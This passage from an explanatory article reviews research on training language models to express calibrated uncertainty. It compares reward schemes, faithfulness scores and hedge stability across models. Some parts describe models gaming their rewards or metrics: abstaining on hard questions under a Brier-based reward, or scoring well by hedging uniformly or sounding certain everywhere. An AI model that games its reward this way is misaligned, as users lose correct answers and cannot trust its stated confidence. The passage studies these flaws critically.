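| Correctness minus the log loss | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness minus about a fifth of the log loss | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% | 53.3% |

With twice the Brier loss, the model lost about a sixth of its right answers to easy questions and more than half of those to hard ones. This would be expected if the model gives up when its best answer has less than a 50% chance of being right. In some cases it wrote "Unknown" and stated a confidence of 0.

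The theory shows which behavior earns the most reward, but not whether training will produce it. On another set of math problems, the reward with twice the Brier loss did almost no harm. But a reward that combines the Brier and log scores, which is safe in theory, reduced accuracy on the easy math problems in the table from 53% to 33%.

Different safe rewards can also lead to different errors. Tan and colleagues designed some that penalize overconfidence more than underconfidence, and others that do the reverse. A model maximizes its expected reward under all of them by stating its actual confidence, but training rarely teaches it to do this exactly. The models tended to be less overconfident when the reward penalized overconfidence more heavily. A developer who worries more about overconfidence than underconfidence could therefore choose a reward that penalizes it more.

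### Does the skill transfer?

Wu and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters on math problems, then tested it on 100 very hard ones. When trained for correctness alone, it was right 36% of the time, with a gap of 56 points between confidence and accuracy. With the Brier-style reward, it was right 40% of the time and the gap was 18 points, close to the 16 points of OpenAI's much larger GPT-5. The smaller model was also better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, giving a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one 90% of the time, compared with 71% for GPT-5.

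They also tested the model on obscure factual questions, without further training, and concluded that calibration can transfer to new subjects. The evidence is mixed. The chance that a right answer received higher confidence than a wrong one rose from 56% to 70%. But the model was right only 6% of the time, and the gap between its confidence and its accuracy fell only from 82 points to 46, so a reader who took its numbers at face value would still trust it far too much.

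Longer answers raise another difficulty, because a solution may contain ten steps while the developer knows only whether the final answer was right. Wu and colleagues had the model state its confidence in each step, then combined these into a single number to score. Multiplying them gave good results for whole solutions but not for single steps. If a wrong solution has ten steps, each with a stated confidence of 80%, the product is 11%, which is suitably low for the whole solution, but each step still looks likely to be right. If the lowest number is used instead, the model can reach 11% only by giving some step a confidence of 11%. When GPT-5 graded the individual steps, the gap was 31 points with multiplication and 26 with the lowest number, down from 46 before training.

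*ConfTuner* avoids giving the model an incentive to answer wrongly by scoring only the confidence token, which comes after the model has written its answer. Training on 2,000 questions reduced the gap for a Llama model from 48 points to 4 on similar questions, and from 28 to 11 on average across five datasets. The average gap for a Qwen model fell less, from 38 points to 29.

### Comparing hedges with the model's own consistency

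An outsider can't see a weather forecaster's judgment, but a researcher can partly measure a language model's by asking it the same question many times, each time with no memory of its earlier answers. If the question asks for a year and the model gives the same one 18 times out of 20, the researcher can treat 90% as its confidence in that year and check whether its wording conveys about that much confidence.

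In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) call this match *faithful uncertainty*. They want models to aim for it because they doubt that models can learn to tell all their true answers from their false ones. In their simulation of a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time, withholding enough doubtful answers to reduce the errors to 5% also meant withholding 52% of the right answers. If the model hedges its doubtful answers instead, readers still get the right answers among them.

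The calculation has three steps:

1. Find the model's confidence in each claim. This is 1 minus the share of repeated answers that contradict the claim.
2. Find the claim's *decisiveness*, which is the probability a reader would give it judging only from the wording. In practice, another language model estimates this.
3. Average the absolute gap between the two over all the claims in an answer, and subtract the result from 1.

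If a model gives an answer in 60% of samples but words it in a way that suggests 90%, its faithfulness is 0.7. Scoring by the absolute gap pushes ordinary forecasts to 0% or 100%, but this is less of a problem here because the score compares the wording with a measured percentage instead of a yes-or-no outcome. If the researcher drew only one extra sample, that percentage would always be 0% or 100%, and the score would again push the wording to those extremes.

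Faithfulness doesn't require the model to be right. A model that gives the same wrong date 20 times out of 20 and sounds certain has a perfect faithfulness score, but its Brier loss is 1 if readers take its wording to mean 100%. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes", which only more knowledge can fix.

Consistency is also an imperfect measure of belief. Suppose a model puts the chance of rain at 70% but answers "yes" every time it is asked whether it will rain. Repeated sampling would put its confidence at 100%. Training for correctness encourages this, because the most probable answer earns the highest expected reward. A model can therefore become more consistent without learning anything, and more confident wording then counts as faithful.

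### What does a faithfulness score of 0.5 mean?

Most models are highly consistent on most questions, so a model could get a good average by always sounding sure. To prevent this, researchers sort answers into bands by the model's confidence, average the faithfulness within each band, and average the bands. Yona and colleagues state that leading models typically score 0.5 to 0.7 on this measure, and that a model whose wording is unrelated to its confidence scores 0.5.

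That holds for a model that always sounds certain, but not for every uninformative model. If the model's confidence is spread evenly within each band, the scores are:

| How the model words its answers | Score |
|---|---|
| Always certain | 0.50 |
| Certainly true or certainly false, by coin toss | 0.50 |
| Any probability from 0 to 100%, at random | 0.67 |
| Always 50% | 0.75 |
| Always its actual confidence | 1.00 |

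A model that added "there is a 50% chance" to every answer would be off by 25 points on average and 50 at most, for a score of 0.75. Readers couldn't tell from its wording which answers to trust, but it would score higher than the leading models. Yona and colleagues warn against hedging everything equally, yet the measure rewards it. A score below 0.75 therefore doesn't show that a model's hedges carry any information.

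### Training models to be faithful

*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* reports a large improvement on this measure. Three models scored 0.52 or 0.53 before training, and 0.55 to 0.59 when the researchers asked them to express uncertainty. After learning to imitate answers with suitable hedges within their sentences, they scored 0.71 to 0.79. Adding the hedge as a separate sentence, such as "It is likely", worked less well, with scores of 0.59 to 0.73. The researchers also measured accuracy for one model, and it fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points.

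The best of these scores are only slightly above the 0.75 that a constant forecast of 50% would get. The trained models vary their hedges, so they probably convey more than a constant forecast would, but measuring whether stronger hedges go with higher confidence would give better evidence.

Training a model directly on its faithfulness score would create another loophole. A model that answered "Paris" to every question and sounded certain would score perfectly, because its answers would be as consistent as its wording implied. The model can improve this score by changing the confidence that its wording has to match, much as it can improve its Brier loss by changing its answer. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* largely avoids this problem because its training examples keep the model's own sampled answers and change only the wording.

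Liu and colleagues, who use reinforcement learning to match a model's stated confidence to its consistency, also reward correctness and calibration against the facts. Their main innovation is to have the model judge its own performance. For each question, the model writes several answers with a confidence score for every sentence, then predicts what share of an answer's scores are faithful. Training reinforces answers that are more faithful than the average for that question, and gives up to twice the weight to those whose faithfulness the model predicted well. If it predicts 90% and the true share is 50%, the weight is

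1 + (1 − (0.9 − 0.5)²) = 1.84,

compared with 2 for a perfect prediction. Liu and colleagues report improvements of up to 63% over ordinary reinforcement learning.

### Do a model's hedges keep their meaning?

A model might use "perhaps" consistently for answers it gives 90% of the time. Anyone who read the word in the usual way would think the model unfaithful, but a listener could learn its private meaning, as clients can learn a forecaster's. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tests whether models' hedges are stable enough for this. Liu and Cohan gave 13 models questions from 11 datasets, and defined each hedge's value as the model's average consistency in the sentences where it used that hedge. The calculation doesn't use any human or simulated reading of the hedge.

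Within a dataset, a hedge's value predicted the model's confidence in new sentences with an average error of 8 to 16 points. When Liu and Cohan applied values from one dataset to another, the average error rose to between 12 and 29 points. For GPT-5, it rose from 11 to 26. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest errors, 8 and 12 points, but its hedges all had nearly the same value, so a listener could predict its confidence almost as well by ignoring which hedge it used.

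For 10 of the 13 models, hedges tended to have clearly higher values on datasets where the model was more often right. A listener who learned what "probably" meant on easy questions would therefore trust it too much on hard ones.

The models seemed better at ranking their hedges consistently. If "likely" went with higher confidence than "possibly" on one dataset, it usually did on others too. But for most of the models, the clearest signal was whether they hedged at all. Liu and Cohan had counted the absence of a hedge as a hedge, and when they left out unhedged sentences, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, though it stayed at about 0.78 for the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B.

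### Where the listener returns

Measuring faithfulness usually requires a number for what the wording conveys, so a person or a model still has to read it. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, GPT-5 rated the answers. Its ratings of 100 answers correlated at 0.92 with the researchers' own, but the researchers had based theirs on the published averages from Vogel and colleagues, which they had also used to choose the hedges. The correlation therefore shows that GPT-5 can follow those averages, but it doesn't show whether readers interpret the hedges that way.

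Some of the trained models' sentences would probably confuse people. When the researchers asked who directed the film *Two of Us*, one model's top answer was "It is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director". In the table, "unlikely" means a confidence of 20–30%, so the sentence may be faithful to the model's confidence. But a person who asked for a name would probably take it as a reason to rule Elsley out, even though he was the model's best guess.

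Even if a model is trained on numbers, someone still has to interpret its words when it uses them. *ConfTuner* reports a test in which a Llama model trained to state percentages expressed its uncertainty in its own words, and GPT-4o estimated the confidence they conveyed. Across five datasets, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 19 points for the untrained model's words, 15 for the trained model's words and 11 for its percentages. Some of the benefit of training carried over to words, but on one dataset the trained model's wording was less calibrated than the untrained model's. The test doesn't separate the remaining error due to the model's choice of words from the error due to GPT-4o's reading of them. In another test, the model could say only "high", "medium" or "low". That test could measure whether right answers got stronger words than wrong ones, but not calibration,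 because nobody had defined what probabilities the three words stood for.

The listener also matters when forecasts are given as numbers. Some of Mandel and Irwin's readers gave estimates outside a printed range, and a reader who takes a number exactly as stated may still misunderstand which event it describes. Damani and colleagues' training on the multi-paragraph questions counted an answer as right only if it matched the reference text exactly. A model trained this way learns to predict whether its answer will match, so it should state lower confidence in a true answer when its wording might differ from the reference.

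A single number also leaves out the reason for the doubt. Yona and colleagues point out that a model may be unsure because it lacks the knowledge or because the question is ambiguous. "60%" could describe either case, but the reader should look for another source if the model lacks the knowledge and rephrase the question if it is ambiguous.

The two kinds of training can give the same number different meanings. Suppose a model gives an answer in 90% of samples, and answers it repeats that often are right 60% of the time. A model trained to be faithful should say "90%", and one trained on correctness minus the Brier loss should say "60%". If a reader takes "90%" as the chance that the answer is right, the reader's expected Brier loss is 0.09 higher than with "60%", even though the model has reported its consistency accurately.
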